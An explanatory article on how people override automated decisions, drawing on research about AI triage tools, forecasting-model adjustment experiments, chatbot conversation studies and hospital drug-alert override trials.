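# Overriding automated decisions in AI-assisted professional work

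## What it means to override an automated decision

An override is a person's decision to reject, change or reverse what an automated system has decided, recommended or done. Nurses, loan officers, teachers, judges and programmers now work with systems that score, classify, recommend or act, and employers often expect them to correct these systems when the output is wrong. Whether they can depends on what they know about the case, how long a correction takes, who has to agree to it, and whether there is still time to stop the action. Research on overrides goes back to the 1950s, when psychologists compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. It now covers hospital software, courts and AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

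Triage nurses, who sort emergency patients by urgency, decide many times a shift whether to override an automated recommendation. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, studied a system that three American emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The system estimates a patient's probabilities of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission from their age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known medical problems and means of arrival. It recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent, if the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, and otherwise uses the probability of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. The nurse sees the recommended level on screen within seconds, with an explanation in ordinary language, and may assign a different level.

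Suppose the system recommends level 4 and the nurse, looking at the patient, thinks the right level is 2. Staff see the most urgent patients at once, while patients at levels 4 and 5 commonly go to a fast track, sometimes without a bed. If the nurse enters a 2, she reclassifies the patient, which means she moves the case out of the category the system gave it and into another. The override rate is the share of outputs that she and her colleagues reject or change. Friction is the time, effort, explanation or permission that a change requires. A single click adds little friction, and a written justification or a call to a supervisor adds more. The most extreme form is a hard stop, an alert or rule that the user cannot dismiss from the screen.

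Even a recommendation that nurses are free to ignore can shift many decisions. In the departments Levin and colleagues studied, nurses assigned 23.9 percent of visits to levels 4 and 5 before the departments adopted the system and 35.4 percent afterwards.

### Before, during and after an action

The triage nurse steps in before the system's output has affected the patient. Software that acts by itself can also allow a person to step in early, through an approval prompt, which is a request for a person's permission before the system takes an action. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of a warehouse system that decides to reorder goods. A person reviews the order and adjusts its timing or quantity if necessary before anyone carries it out.

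A person can also step in while the system is running. Herrmann's example is a car that parks itself. The driver sees preschoolers coming and pauses the maneuver until they have passed. Or she notices that the car is about to roll over the unprotected soil around a tree, and she parks it herself. The second case is a takeover, in which a person interrupts a running system to do some steps by hand and may then hand control back.

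Once the system has acted, a person can still override the decision through reversal (also called undo or rollback), which restores the earlier state. If exact restoration is impossible, the person may be able to make up for the effect through compensation, such as a refund.

The timing of an override changes what it requires of people. Approval comes before any harm, but every prompt interrupts somebody, and a person who must approve each step does much of the work the system was supposed to save. Takeover requires someone who is watching and who understands the situation well enough to continue from the middle. Reversal does not require constant watching, but it works only on effects that can still be undone. For example, a clerk can cancel an order that has not shipped, but nobody can recall a drug from a patient's bloodstream. A count of interventions is a poor measure of a design unless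 it is reported with the completion rate, the share of tasks carried through to a correct end, because constant interruption can stall tasks that would have gone well and too little lets tasks finish wrongly.

### From rejecting one output to changing the rule behind it

People can do more than reject a wrong output. Herrmann, of Ruhr University Bochum, sorts interventions into six levels, with one version for continuous control (cars, aircraft, smart homes) and one for decisions about individual cases. The table shows the version for individual cases, with his examples from warehouses and deliveries.

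| Level | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rejects the output; the system decides again when new information arrives or a deadline passes | Delay one order until a storm is over |
| 2 | Rejects or modifies the decision in the current case | Enter the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Changes the data, threshold or rule behind the decision in the current case | Enter a rule that takes certain goods off priority handling |
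| 4 | Changes parameters or rules in order to explore the effect on the current case | Keep a route planner off one road to see whether rush-hour transport gets faster |
| 5 | Changes parameters or rules for certain types of future case | Hold back some kinds of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several interdependent cases, with the side effects in view | Put an order on hold until a court ruling, although other deliveries depend on it |

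At level 1, the emergency department nurse sets the recommendation aside until she has a second blood-pressure reading. At level 2, she replaces the recommended category 4 with a 2. At level 3, she corrects a mistyped heart rate or lowers a threshold for this patient, then lets the system compute the category again.

Herrmann orders the levels by mental effort, by which he chiefly means planning. Rejecting an output takes one decision, whereas changing a threshold requires predicting its effect, and the later levels require watching for the result and adjusting. He derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and has not tested it empirically. The order probably does not hold in every case, since correcting a typing error is easier than working out a new triage level from scratch. The scheme also omits handing the problem to someone else, which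 *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) counts as a way of intervening, along with overwriting a decision and changing an input.

Herrmann describes every intervention as temporary and exceptional. It applies to one case or for a limited time, and then the automated process resumes. He distinguishes interventions from emergency stops and reconfigurations. An emergency stop ends the process altogether, and restarting may be slow. Some truck drivers, for example, switch off the automatic brake assistant where cars join the highway, because it brakes when they do not want it to, and then forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would avoid this. A reconfiguration changes the system permanently. Herrmann gives the example of an office coffee machine, where using a knob that adds water to one cup is an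 intervention, while using a knob that changes every later cup is a reconfiguration, which the next colleague may not expect. He argues that when people keep making the same correction, somebody should reconfigure the system.

This describes a well-functioning warehouse better than triage, where the nurse must decide every patient's urgency level and disagreement is an ordinary part of the job. It still provides a useful test, which is that a high override rate means either the system or the people correcting it need attention.

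Herrmann sets out the following requirements for the interface:

- The user can easily find the information needed to decide whether and how to intervene, and what the effects might be, without having to remember the system's earlier state.
- Everyone affected can see when an intervention begins and ends, and who is in control at each point.
- The controls are as quick to reach and as easy to use as an emergency stop button.
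- The user can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects.
- The system keeps a record of interventions and their effects, ideally with the user's reasons.
- The user can choose among the levels in the table, as far as they suit the work.
- The user can aim the correction at the part that failed, whether the system sensed something wrongly, decided wrongly or acted wrongly.

Some items on the list conflict. Written reasons help the people who later repair the system, but they make the control slower to use than a stop button. The list is based on argument and on older rules of interface design. Herrmann knows of no complete interface of this kind, which makes the idea hard to test. He adds that many employees will dare to reject an AI result only if their organization protects them when they do. For example, when UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, introduced a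 triage tool, its leaders assured the nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*.

### The broken leg

The clearest reason to override an automated decision is a relevant fact that the system does not have. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1957 essay *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* Meehl imagined a sociologist predicting whether a certain professor will go to the movies on a given night. An equation that uses the professor's age, academic field and introversion score gives a probability of 0.90. The family doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, and the sociologist should drop the equation. Meehl explained that the equation had no term for broken legs because they are so rare that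 none had occurred in the several hundred cases used to build it. The sociologist can still use the fact because he knows that a broken leg makes it hard to get about.

A broken-leg case is one in which a person knows a decisive fact that the model does not have. But if the nurse raises a patient's level because of a fast heart rate that the system has already taken into account, she is counting the same evidence twice.

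Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* recounts a case involving Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Henderson, Nevada. The hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Euronews (2025) reported that the hospital's protocol then called for a large dose of intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and warned that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument stepped in and changed the treatment. The account is Hart's, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. Even so, it shows that an override may have little to do with what happens on the screen. Hart had to resist a colleague's instruction, and it took a physician's authority to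 settle the matter.

Meehl did not regard such cases as a general licence to overrule formulas. In 1954 he concluded from his research that statistical prediction usually does better than clinical judgment, and *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, judged that this conclusion had held up extremely well. In a 1989 *Science* article, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

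Within weeks, a nurse at the UMass Memorial hospitals disagreed with the triage tool about how ill a patient was, and about 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. TechTarget heard this from a senior director who supports the tool, and one case cannot show whether the nurse or the tool generally judges better. In a larger comparison, Taylor and colleagues' *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, nurses who often disagreed with the AI also did worse than the AI would have done alone, while nurses who mostly agreed with it generally did better. Nobody assigned the nurses to disagree, so this does not prove that disagreement caused the mistakes, and less skilled nurses may have disagreed more.

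### Two opposite errors, and what friction does to them

A reviewer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. At triage, accepting a wrong urgency level may send a seriously ill patient to the fast track for minor cases. Overriding a correct level may do the same if the nurse lowers the urgency. If she raises it, other patients wait longer.

A person can err by accepting a wrong automated output or by overriding a correct one, and a different tendency makes each error more likely. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate than people. A single mistake doesn't prove either tendency, because a nurse can weigh everything she knows correctly and still turn out to be wrong through bad luck.

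A simple model shows how friction enters. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *q* be the probability that the output is wrong, given all that the person knows. *L* is the loss that a correct override averts, *M* the loss that a mistaken override causes, and *c* the friction, all in the same unit. The person gains by overriding only if

*qL* − (1 − *q*)*M* > *c*, or equivalently *q* > (*M* + *c*) / (*L* + *M*).

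With *L* = *M* = 100 and no friction, she should override when *q* exceeds 0.5, meaning the output is more likely wrong than right. The threshold rises to 0.6 at *c* = 20 and 0.8 at *c* = 60. At *c* = 100, overriding never brings a net gain, because even when the output is certain to be wrong, the friction cancels the entire gain of 100. Friction raises the threshold less when the stakes are higher. If a missed emergency counts as a loss of 900 and an unnecessary bed as a loss of 100, the threshold is 0.10 without friction and only 0.12 at *c* = 20.

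That last result assumes that the nurse feels the patient's loss as her own. In practice, the patient bears most of the loss while the nurse deals with the friction, so a tired or hurried nurse may act as if *L* were much smaller than it is.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) derive much the same result in *When Thinking Pays Off* for a person who can either accept AI advice or work out the answer herself. If a right answer earns a reward, a wrong one brings a penalty and independent work takes effort, she does best to accept the advice even when the AI is somewhat less accurate than she is. The largest accuracy gap she should tolerate equals the effort divided by the sum of reward and penalty. With an effort of 10 and a sum of 100, someone who would be right 80 percent of the time gains nothing by working out the answer herself if the AI is right 70 percent of the time. This kind of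 overreliance can occur without bias or ignorance. Holstein and colleagues also paid 180 people to classify distorted images with AI advice. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced overreliance and improved results when it applied only to images on which the AI's confidence was low. When a fixed bonus applied to every image, people sacrificed accuracy to earn it.

Accepting the AI's answer can also carry a penalty. In the model in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers incur one when others see them rely on AI, so they keep their own answer even in some cases where the AI's is more likely to be right. This penalty acts as negative friction in the threshold formula. At *c* = −20, with *L* and *M* at 100, the person overrides once *q* reaches 0.4. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for takeovers. The higher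 the cost of the human taking control, relative to that of handing control to the machine, the more inclined to intervene she must be before a takeover is worthwhile.

Meehl's warning gives friction a use, because friction can prevent mistaken overrides. Without it, a person who estimates *q* at 0.6 when it is really 0.4 would override, at an expected loss of 20. Friction of 30 raises the threshold to 0.65 and stops her. It also stops a colleague whose estimate of 0.6 is correct, and whose override would have been worth 20 on average before friction. The right amount of friction therefore depends on how well people judge *q*, which is why the hospital evidence on drug alerts matters so much.

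### Why the power to override matters for safety

Most obviously, an override can prevent harm, as Hart's refusal may have done. Overrides can also reveal faults. A single correction to the brake assistant may not indicate a fault, but if drivers suspend it at every highway entrance and someone records this, the engineers know where to look.

The remaining reason is that a person who is responsible for an outcome cannot prevent it if she has no power over it. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective only if she has causal power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly. An override button provides at most the causal power. European law now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, so whether an overseer's power is real or only nominal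 is also a legal question.

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how limiting people's options affects how responsible they feel. They had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, with seven seconds to respond to each. An AI system offered participants six, four, two or one possible actions, depending on their group, and they could also reject all of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash. Participants with only one action felt less responsible than the others, and they also reported less knowledge of the situation and a weaker causal link to the crash. Having two actions removed most of the difference. The participants were laypeople in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Accuracy improved only in the group with one action, which was also the group that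 felt less responsible. The option to reject every action did little to help, because doing nothing could not save the drone, and participants used that option in fewer than 2 percent of decisions.

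## How much people want to correct AI output: forecasting experiments and chatbot conversations

Many professionals don't use statistical forecasts. In a 2009 survey by Vrieze and Grove, only 31 percent of 183 clinical psychologists used algorithms when making clinical predictions. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people avoid algorithms partly because they lose confidence in them faster than in human forecasters who make the same mistakes. Most participants were willing to rely on an algorithm whose record they had not seen. Because users will eventually notice errors in almost any forecasting model, the same researchers tested in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts.

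### Predicting students' test scores

Participants read profiles of real American high school seniors and predicted each student's percentile on a standardized math test. (A student at the 60th percentile did better than about 60 percent of test takers.) Each profile contained nine facts, including the family's socio-economic status and the student's favorite subject. A statistical model built on data from thousands of students predicted the percentiles from the same nine facts. The researchers told all participants that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

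In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory made 20 forecasts each. They earned a $5 bonus if their average error was within 5 percentiles, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error, so a forecaster as accurate as the model would have earned $2. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Before they began, people in three of the groups chose between the model's forecasts and their own. If they chose the model, the first group had to use its forecasts unchanged, the second could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and the third could replace any 10 of the 20. Those who declined the model never saw its forecasts. The fourth group saw the model's forecast for every student and used it as much or as little as they liked.

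A second, online experiment varied how far people could shift each forecast. An earlier draft of the paper by Dietvorst and colleagues also describes an online experiment in which people ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers. The table shows how many people chose the model when they had to decide in advance.

| Task and number of participants | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
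|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory (288) | 32% | 76% with shifts of up to 10 percentiles; 73% with any change to 10 of 20 forecasts |
| Test scores, online (816) | 47% | 71% with shifts of up to 10 percentiles; 71% with up to 5; 68% with up to 2 |
| Airline passengers, online (1,040) | 47% | 75% with shifts of up to 5 ranks; 77% with any change to 10 of 20 forecasts |

The second row shows the central finding, that cutting the limit on adjustments from 10 percentiles to 2 hardly changed the share of people who chose the model. On average, people also used only part of their allowance, shifting the forecasts by 5.0 percentiles when the limit was 10, 2.6 when it was 5 and 1.3 when it was 2.

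### Why the forecasts became more accurate

In both test-score experiments, people who could change the model's forecasts made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not, mainly because they were more likely to use the model. Their corrections contributed little to the difference.

A third experiment, with 818 people online, separates the two effects. For the first ten forecasts, the researchers made some people use the model's forecasts unchanged, let others adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and let the rest change them freely. Everyone had to see the model's forecasts. People who could change nothing were the most accurate, though their lead over those with the 10-percentile limit could be due to chance. People who could change the forecasts freely did significantly worse than those who could change nothing, but earned only about a cent less in bonuses.

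For the next ten forecasts, people could choose their method. Those who used the model and could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who left its forecasts unchanged (18.2). Those who could adjust the forecasts freely missed by 20.3, and those who forecast without the model missed by 24.5.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much depends on keeping the changes small. Let *u* be the share of people who use the model, *m* their average error, and *h* the average error of people who forecast alone. The average error of everyone together is

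*um* + (1 − *u*)*h*.

If 47 percent of people use a model they cannot change, as in the second experiment, the errors from the third experiment give an average error of about 21.5. If 71 percent use a model they can change by up to 10 percentiles, the average falls to 19.8. If 71 percent use a model they can change without limit, the average returns to 21.5, which cancels the gain from wider use. These figures are only an illustration, because they combine two experiments and rely on people who picked their own method. In the laboratory, free use still beat the all-or-nothing choice, because everyone with free use saw the model's forecasts and none of them made very large errors.

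The same danger appeared in the airline task, where letting people replace 10 of the 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47 to 77 percent. It did not improve accuracy, partly because people made large changes to the forecasts they replaced.

### Satisfaction and later use

After the first round of the third experiment, people who could not change the model's forecasts were less satisfied with the procedure than people who could. People who could change the forecasts by at most 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could change them without limit.

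The difference carried over into the next round, when 30 percent of people who had been able to change the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12 percent of those who had been unable to. The people who had been able to make changes also rated the model's accuracy more highly relative to their own. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because people in the no-change group made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how well they could forecast.

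The earlier draft also reports that when people learned how large their errors had been, only those who had been unable to change the forecasts became significantly less satisfied and less confident. Yet every participant had seen the procedure err, and this group had been slightly more accurate than the others.

### Influence over the result, or a feeling of control

People may want to correct a model to influence the result, or only to feel that they contributed to it. Their insensitivity to the limit on corrections suggests that they want the feeling. A change of 2 percentiles is tiny compared with a typical error of 17.5, and in the online experiment it could raise the bonus by at most 10 cents. Someone who mainly wanted to influence the result should have found a limit of 2 much less attractive than a limit of 10.

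These results call for caution because each participant saw only one limit, so those offered 2 percentiles didn't know that others could have 10. The researchers tested no limit below 2 and, in the advance choice on test scores, no shift limit above 10. They also didn't test a control that had no effect, which would be the clearest way to tell the two motives apart. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome and care much less about having more of it.

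People also want to be able to correct other people's forecasts. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, letting participants shift forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who chose an algorithm from 46 to 69 percent and the share who chose another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 percent.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, tested a larger kind of control. In the first of three experiments, 211 people in Britain imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and said whether they would prefer an algorithm or a human expert to handle it. Each option had an expected return of either 3 or 21 percent, and the investor either had a final say, meaning that no money left the account without their permission, or had none. Across the three experiments, which had 841 participants and also covered dating, both control and better outcomes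 affected people's choices, and their relative weight depended on the setting. There was little sign of a general dislike of algorithms. People seemed to value real influence and weigh it against results, although the money was imaginary.

The two motives call for different designs. If people want influence, they must be able to make changes large enough to fix the errors they detect. Suppose a model puts a student at the 80th percentile, but her teacher knows that she took the test with a high fever and left half of it blank. In this broken-leg case, a limit of 2 percentiles would let the teacher lower the prediction only to 78. The experiments excluded such cases by design, since the model and the participants had the same nine facts. Forecasters in companies often know more than the model does. The draft by Dietvorst and colleagues cites a 2009 study by Fildes, Goodwin, Lawrence and Nikolopoulos,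 who found that supply-chain experts' large adjustments reduced errors and their small ones did not. A cap on the size of adjustments would block the large ones that helped.

If people want only a feeling of control, letting them make a token adjustment is enough to get them to use the system. With a good model, this may help them, because they end up with better forecasts than they would have made alone. But the same adjustment could make people equally comfortable with a poor model, and they might then forgive errors that should have made them stop using it.

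Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found signs of such unearned trust. They gave the test-score task to 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, who chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person. The two sources were equally accurate, and participants knew it. When people could not adjust the recommendation, they chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time. Letting them adjust it without limit raised that share by 7 percentage points and raised their confidence in their final predictions from 41 to 48 on a 100-point scale, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to change the recommendations with the largest errors than those with small ones, and changed them by less when they did. They received no feedback on their accuracy during the task, as is normal in many jobs. Because people's confidence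 is a poor guide to whether their changes help, designers who let people adjust recommendations need another way to check.

### Replications and reviews

The finding that people are more willing to use a model when they can adjust its predictions has held up fairly well. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. The model's predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average. When people had to accept them unchanged, 51.1 percent chose to use the model, compared with 73.9 percent when they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes.

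Accuracy improved as well. The average error was 128 bikes with no changes allowed, 110 with limited changes and 100 with free use, although the difference between limited changes and free use could be due to chance. As in Dietvorst and colleagues' laboratory, everyone with free use saw the model's predictions, whereas people in the other groups could decline them. Of the 68 participants who beat the model, 67 had seen its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that some people found and corrected the model's weaknesses, but some of these results may be luck, since each person made only 20 predictions.

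Bohlen and colleagues also tested explaining the model as an alternative to giving people control. Some participants saw graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors affected its predictions. Of these participants, 63.9 percent chose the model, compared with 60.2 percent of those who saw no graphs, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graphs may still have had a modest benefit, since the researchers estimate that they would have needed 1,289 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed.

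In another replication, on two online platforms, Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) only partly confirmed that control over the output makes people more willing to use a model. Their paper, also titled *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, reports problems reproducing the earlier results.

Reviews of the wider literature suggest that the starting level of aversion varies widely. A meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, summarized by MIT Sloan (2025), found that people often prefer human decisions even when AI performs better, but readily use AI for tasks such as forecasting stock trends. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce aversion and found a small average effect of 0.23. Changing the setting in which people use the algorithm had a larger effect, 0.55. The most promising examples of such changes include telling people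 how many others found the algorithm useful, so the 0.55 figure does not estimate the effect of letting people override the algorithm.

Most of these experiments test whether people will adopt a model at all. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and of the US Military Academy at West Point identified airplanes with AI advice. They rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, and both groups did this significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. The researchers counted every rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion, whether or not the person had seen the system err, though some rejections may have been honest mistakes in identifying the airplanes.

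### What people do with a chatbot's answers

A chatbot user can ask for almost any change by typing a sentence. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied how people use that freedom in 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website, from April 25 to May 9, 2026. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, its tool for studying conversations without exposing them. A language model labelled each conversation, and the researchers received results only for clusters of conversations.

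The labels describe the main thing a user did with the output:

- Direct use: took it without edits or follow-up questions.
- Understand: asked for explanations or more detail.
- Adapt: reworked it substantially to fit their own situation.
- Critique: found fault with it and asked for specific changes.
- Reject: visibly disengaged from it.

The model also sorted tasks into four levels of stakes, based on how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage it could do. Examples, from lowest to highest, are personal notes, a draft presentation for a team, a delicate email to a client, and a contract with legal liability.

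Adapting was the most common response at every level of stakes, at 46 percent of conversations at the lowest level, 49 and 60 percent at the next two, and 52 percent at the highest. Direct use fell steadily as the stakes rose, from 21 to 13 percent. Critique was most common for internal team work, at 18 percent, and rejection stayed at 1 to 2 percent. Conversations also grew longer, from an average of 6.5 turns at the lowest stakes to 12.4 at the highest.

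These percentages don't measure how often people override AI output. A user who asks for a shorter letter with her own job title is adapting the output, but she may have found nothing wrong with the first version. Critique and rejection are closer to overrides, and rejection is probably undercounted, because someone who closes the window and writes the letter herself may leave no sign of it. Shao and colleagues also point out that people may edit the text after they leave the site, so unmodified use is probably lower than the figures suggest.

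Adapting and critique both become less common at the highest stakes, and the share of users who mainly ask for explanations rises to 21 percent, from 11 percent one level down. Shao and colleagues describe this at one point as close scrutiny before people rely on the output, and at another as a possible weakening of oversight where it matters most. Both are plausible. A person who asks a chatbot to explain a contract clause may be checking it or may lack the knowledge to change it, and totals for clusters cannot show which.

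Shao and colleagues also measured friction, which they define as anything that slows a user's progress, including vague requests, wrong answers and misunderstandings. This is much broader than the effort of overriding an output. They found friction in 49.7 percent of conversations. In 42.0 percent of those, the user and the model both contributed, typically when the model misread an underspecified request. The model alone was the source in 38.6 percent and the user alone in 19.4 percent.

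The most common response to friction was direct repair, in which users corrected the misunderstanding or supplied what was missing. This happened in 49.7 percent of the conversations with friction. Of these repairs, 61.8 percent ended productively, meaning that the difficulty led to clarification, learning or better output, compared with 67.1 percent of clarifying questions. Among narrower strategies, the rate was 81.5 percent when users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8 percent when they corrected a factual error. Rephrasing the request ended unproductively more often than the other kinds of response.

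This fits Herrmann's advice to let people correct the specific part that failed. It does not prove that specific corrections work better, because users who can name the error may have easier problems. A conversation that ended productively may also have produced a wrong answer, since the labelling model classified how the conversation went and nobody checked the final output against the facts.

The labels were only lightly tested. For each type of label, the researchers compared the model's choices with their own on ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Agreement began at 56 percent, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100 percent on the sampled conversations. This shows that the instructions could fit those examples, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on a quarter of a million others. Small differences between categories therefore deserve less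 weight than the broad decline in direct use.

The data come from one company's consumer accounts and mix professional work with private questions about health or hobbies. They also exclude Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. In an ordinary chat, a wrong draft usually does nothing until the user copies it elsewhere, so the user has time to correct it. An agent may already have acted on its mistake, and the user may have to take over a half-finished task.

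## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals: how hard should an override be?

Researchers have studied hospital overrides for more than two decades, mostly overrides of drug warnings. Clinicians prescribe through order-entry software, which checks each new order against the patient's record and a list of known dangers, such as allergies, excessive doses and harmful combinations. If the order matches an entry on the list, the software shows an alert.

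Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, distinguish passive alerts, which need no response, from interruptive alerts, which hold up the work until the clinician responds. Grizzle and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, describe an interruptive design at six American veterans' medical centers. When a prescriber ordered a drug that could interact with one the patient already took, they had to cancel the order or override the alert. To override an alert for an interaction listed as critical, they also had to type a reason, which went to a pharmacist with the order.

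### Override rates and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 percent. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95 percent of 4.4 million alerts. The software there produced 323 alerts per 100 medications ordered for inpatients.

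An override rate of 95 percent may mean that clinicians dismiss warnings without reading them, or that they read them and rightly judge most of them irrelevant. To find out which, researchers ask pharmacists and doctors to check a sample of overrides against the patients' charts, using written criteria. In an outpatient study by Nanji and others, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, prescribers overrode allergy alerts and kidney-function alerts almost equally often, 77.4 and 78.0 percent of the time. The study's reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 percent of the kidney overrides.

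In an intensive care study from the same review, clinicians overrode kidney alerts most often, at 97.1 percent, and those overrides were also the most likely to be appropriate, at 87.5 percent. They overrode only 2.3 percent of alerts about drugs unsuited to older patients, and 14.3 percent of those overrides were appropriate.

A high share of appropriate overrides doesn't prove that people read the alerts. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, chart reviewers found only 28 of 382 alerts clinically relevant. A physician who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right 93 percent of the time but missed all 28 relevant ones. These alerts came from 20 drugs whose warnings physicians often override, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher for other drugs.

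Wrongly overriding an alert can be dangerous. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of interaction alerts by the 62 primary care providers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. Of the other 158, more than a quarter put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, and about a fifth at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. In Poly and colleagues' review, all five studies that looked for injuries from drugs found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

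Reviewers usually agree closely on whether an override was appropriate, but they may be applying the same poor standard, and a chart can omit something the prescriber knew. The share of drug-interaction alert overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 0 percent in one study to 95 percent in another, probably in part because the criteria differed.

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore even important alerts after seeing too many irrelevant ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that overriding can become a habit. Programmers can develop a similar habit of approving a coding agent's requests. But few researchers have measured fatigue itself. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews.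 Only one specified a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue caused overrides, clinicians would override all kinds of alerts at similar rates. Where the rates differ widely, clinicians may be reading the alerts and misjudging some of them. In that case, a hospital that cut the number of alerts might remove useful ones when it should have made the severe ones clearer. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in the share of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has validated this measure yet.

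### Two trials with different amounts of friction

If clinicians dismiss important alerts too easily, a hospital can make dismissal harder. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania and his colleagues tested two levels of difficulty in randomized trials at two Philadelphia hospitals. Both trials began in August 2006 and concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, especially when taken with certain other drugs.

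Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. The control group received the commercial software's passive alert. The other group received a customized alert that required a response, which was a reason for the override, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath. The desired outcome, not reordering the drug that had triggered the alert, was slightly less common with the customized alert. The required response brought no detectable benefit, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

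The other trial tested an alert that Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls a nearly hard stop. The alert blocks the order unless the clinician confirms, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs. In this trial, the drugs were warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin.

According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician saw a pop-up message that the system could not process the order. She could get past it by entering on the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist to bypass the system. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the usual practice.

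| What the clinician faced | Drug combined with warfarin | Desired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive alert | Anti-inflammatory painkiller | 154 of 560 (28%) |
| Alert requiring a response | Anti-inflammatory painkiller | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Phone call from a pharmacist | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 20 of 148 (13.5%) |
| Nearly hard stop | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 111 of 194 (57.2%) |

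The rows form a rough scale of how hard each override was, but results can be compared fairly only within each trial, because the drugs and control groups differed between trials. In the second trial, the nearly hard stop was about four times as effective as the phone call.

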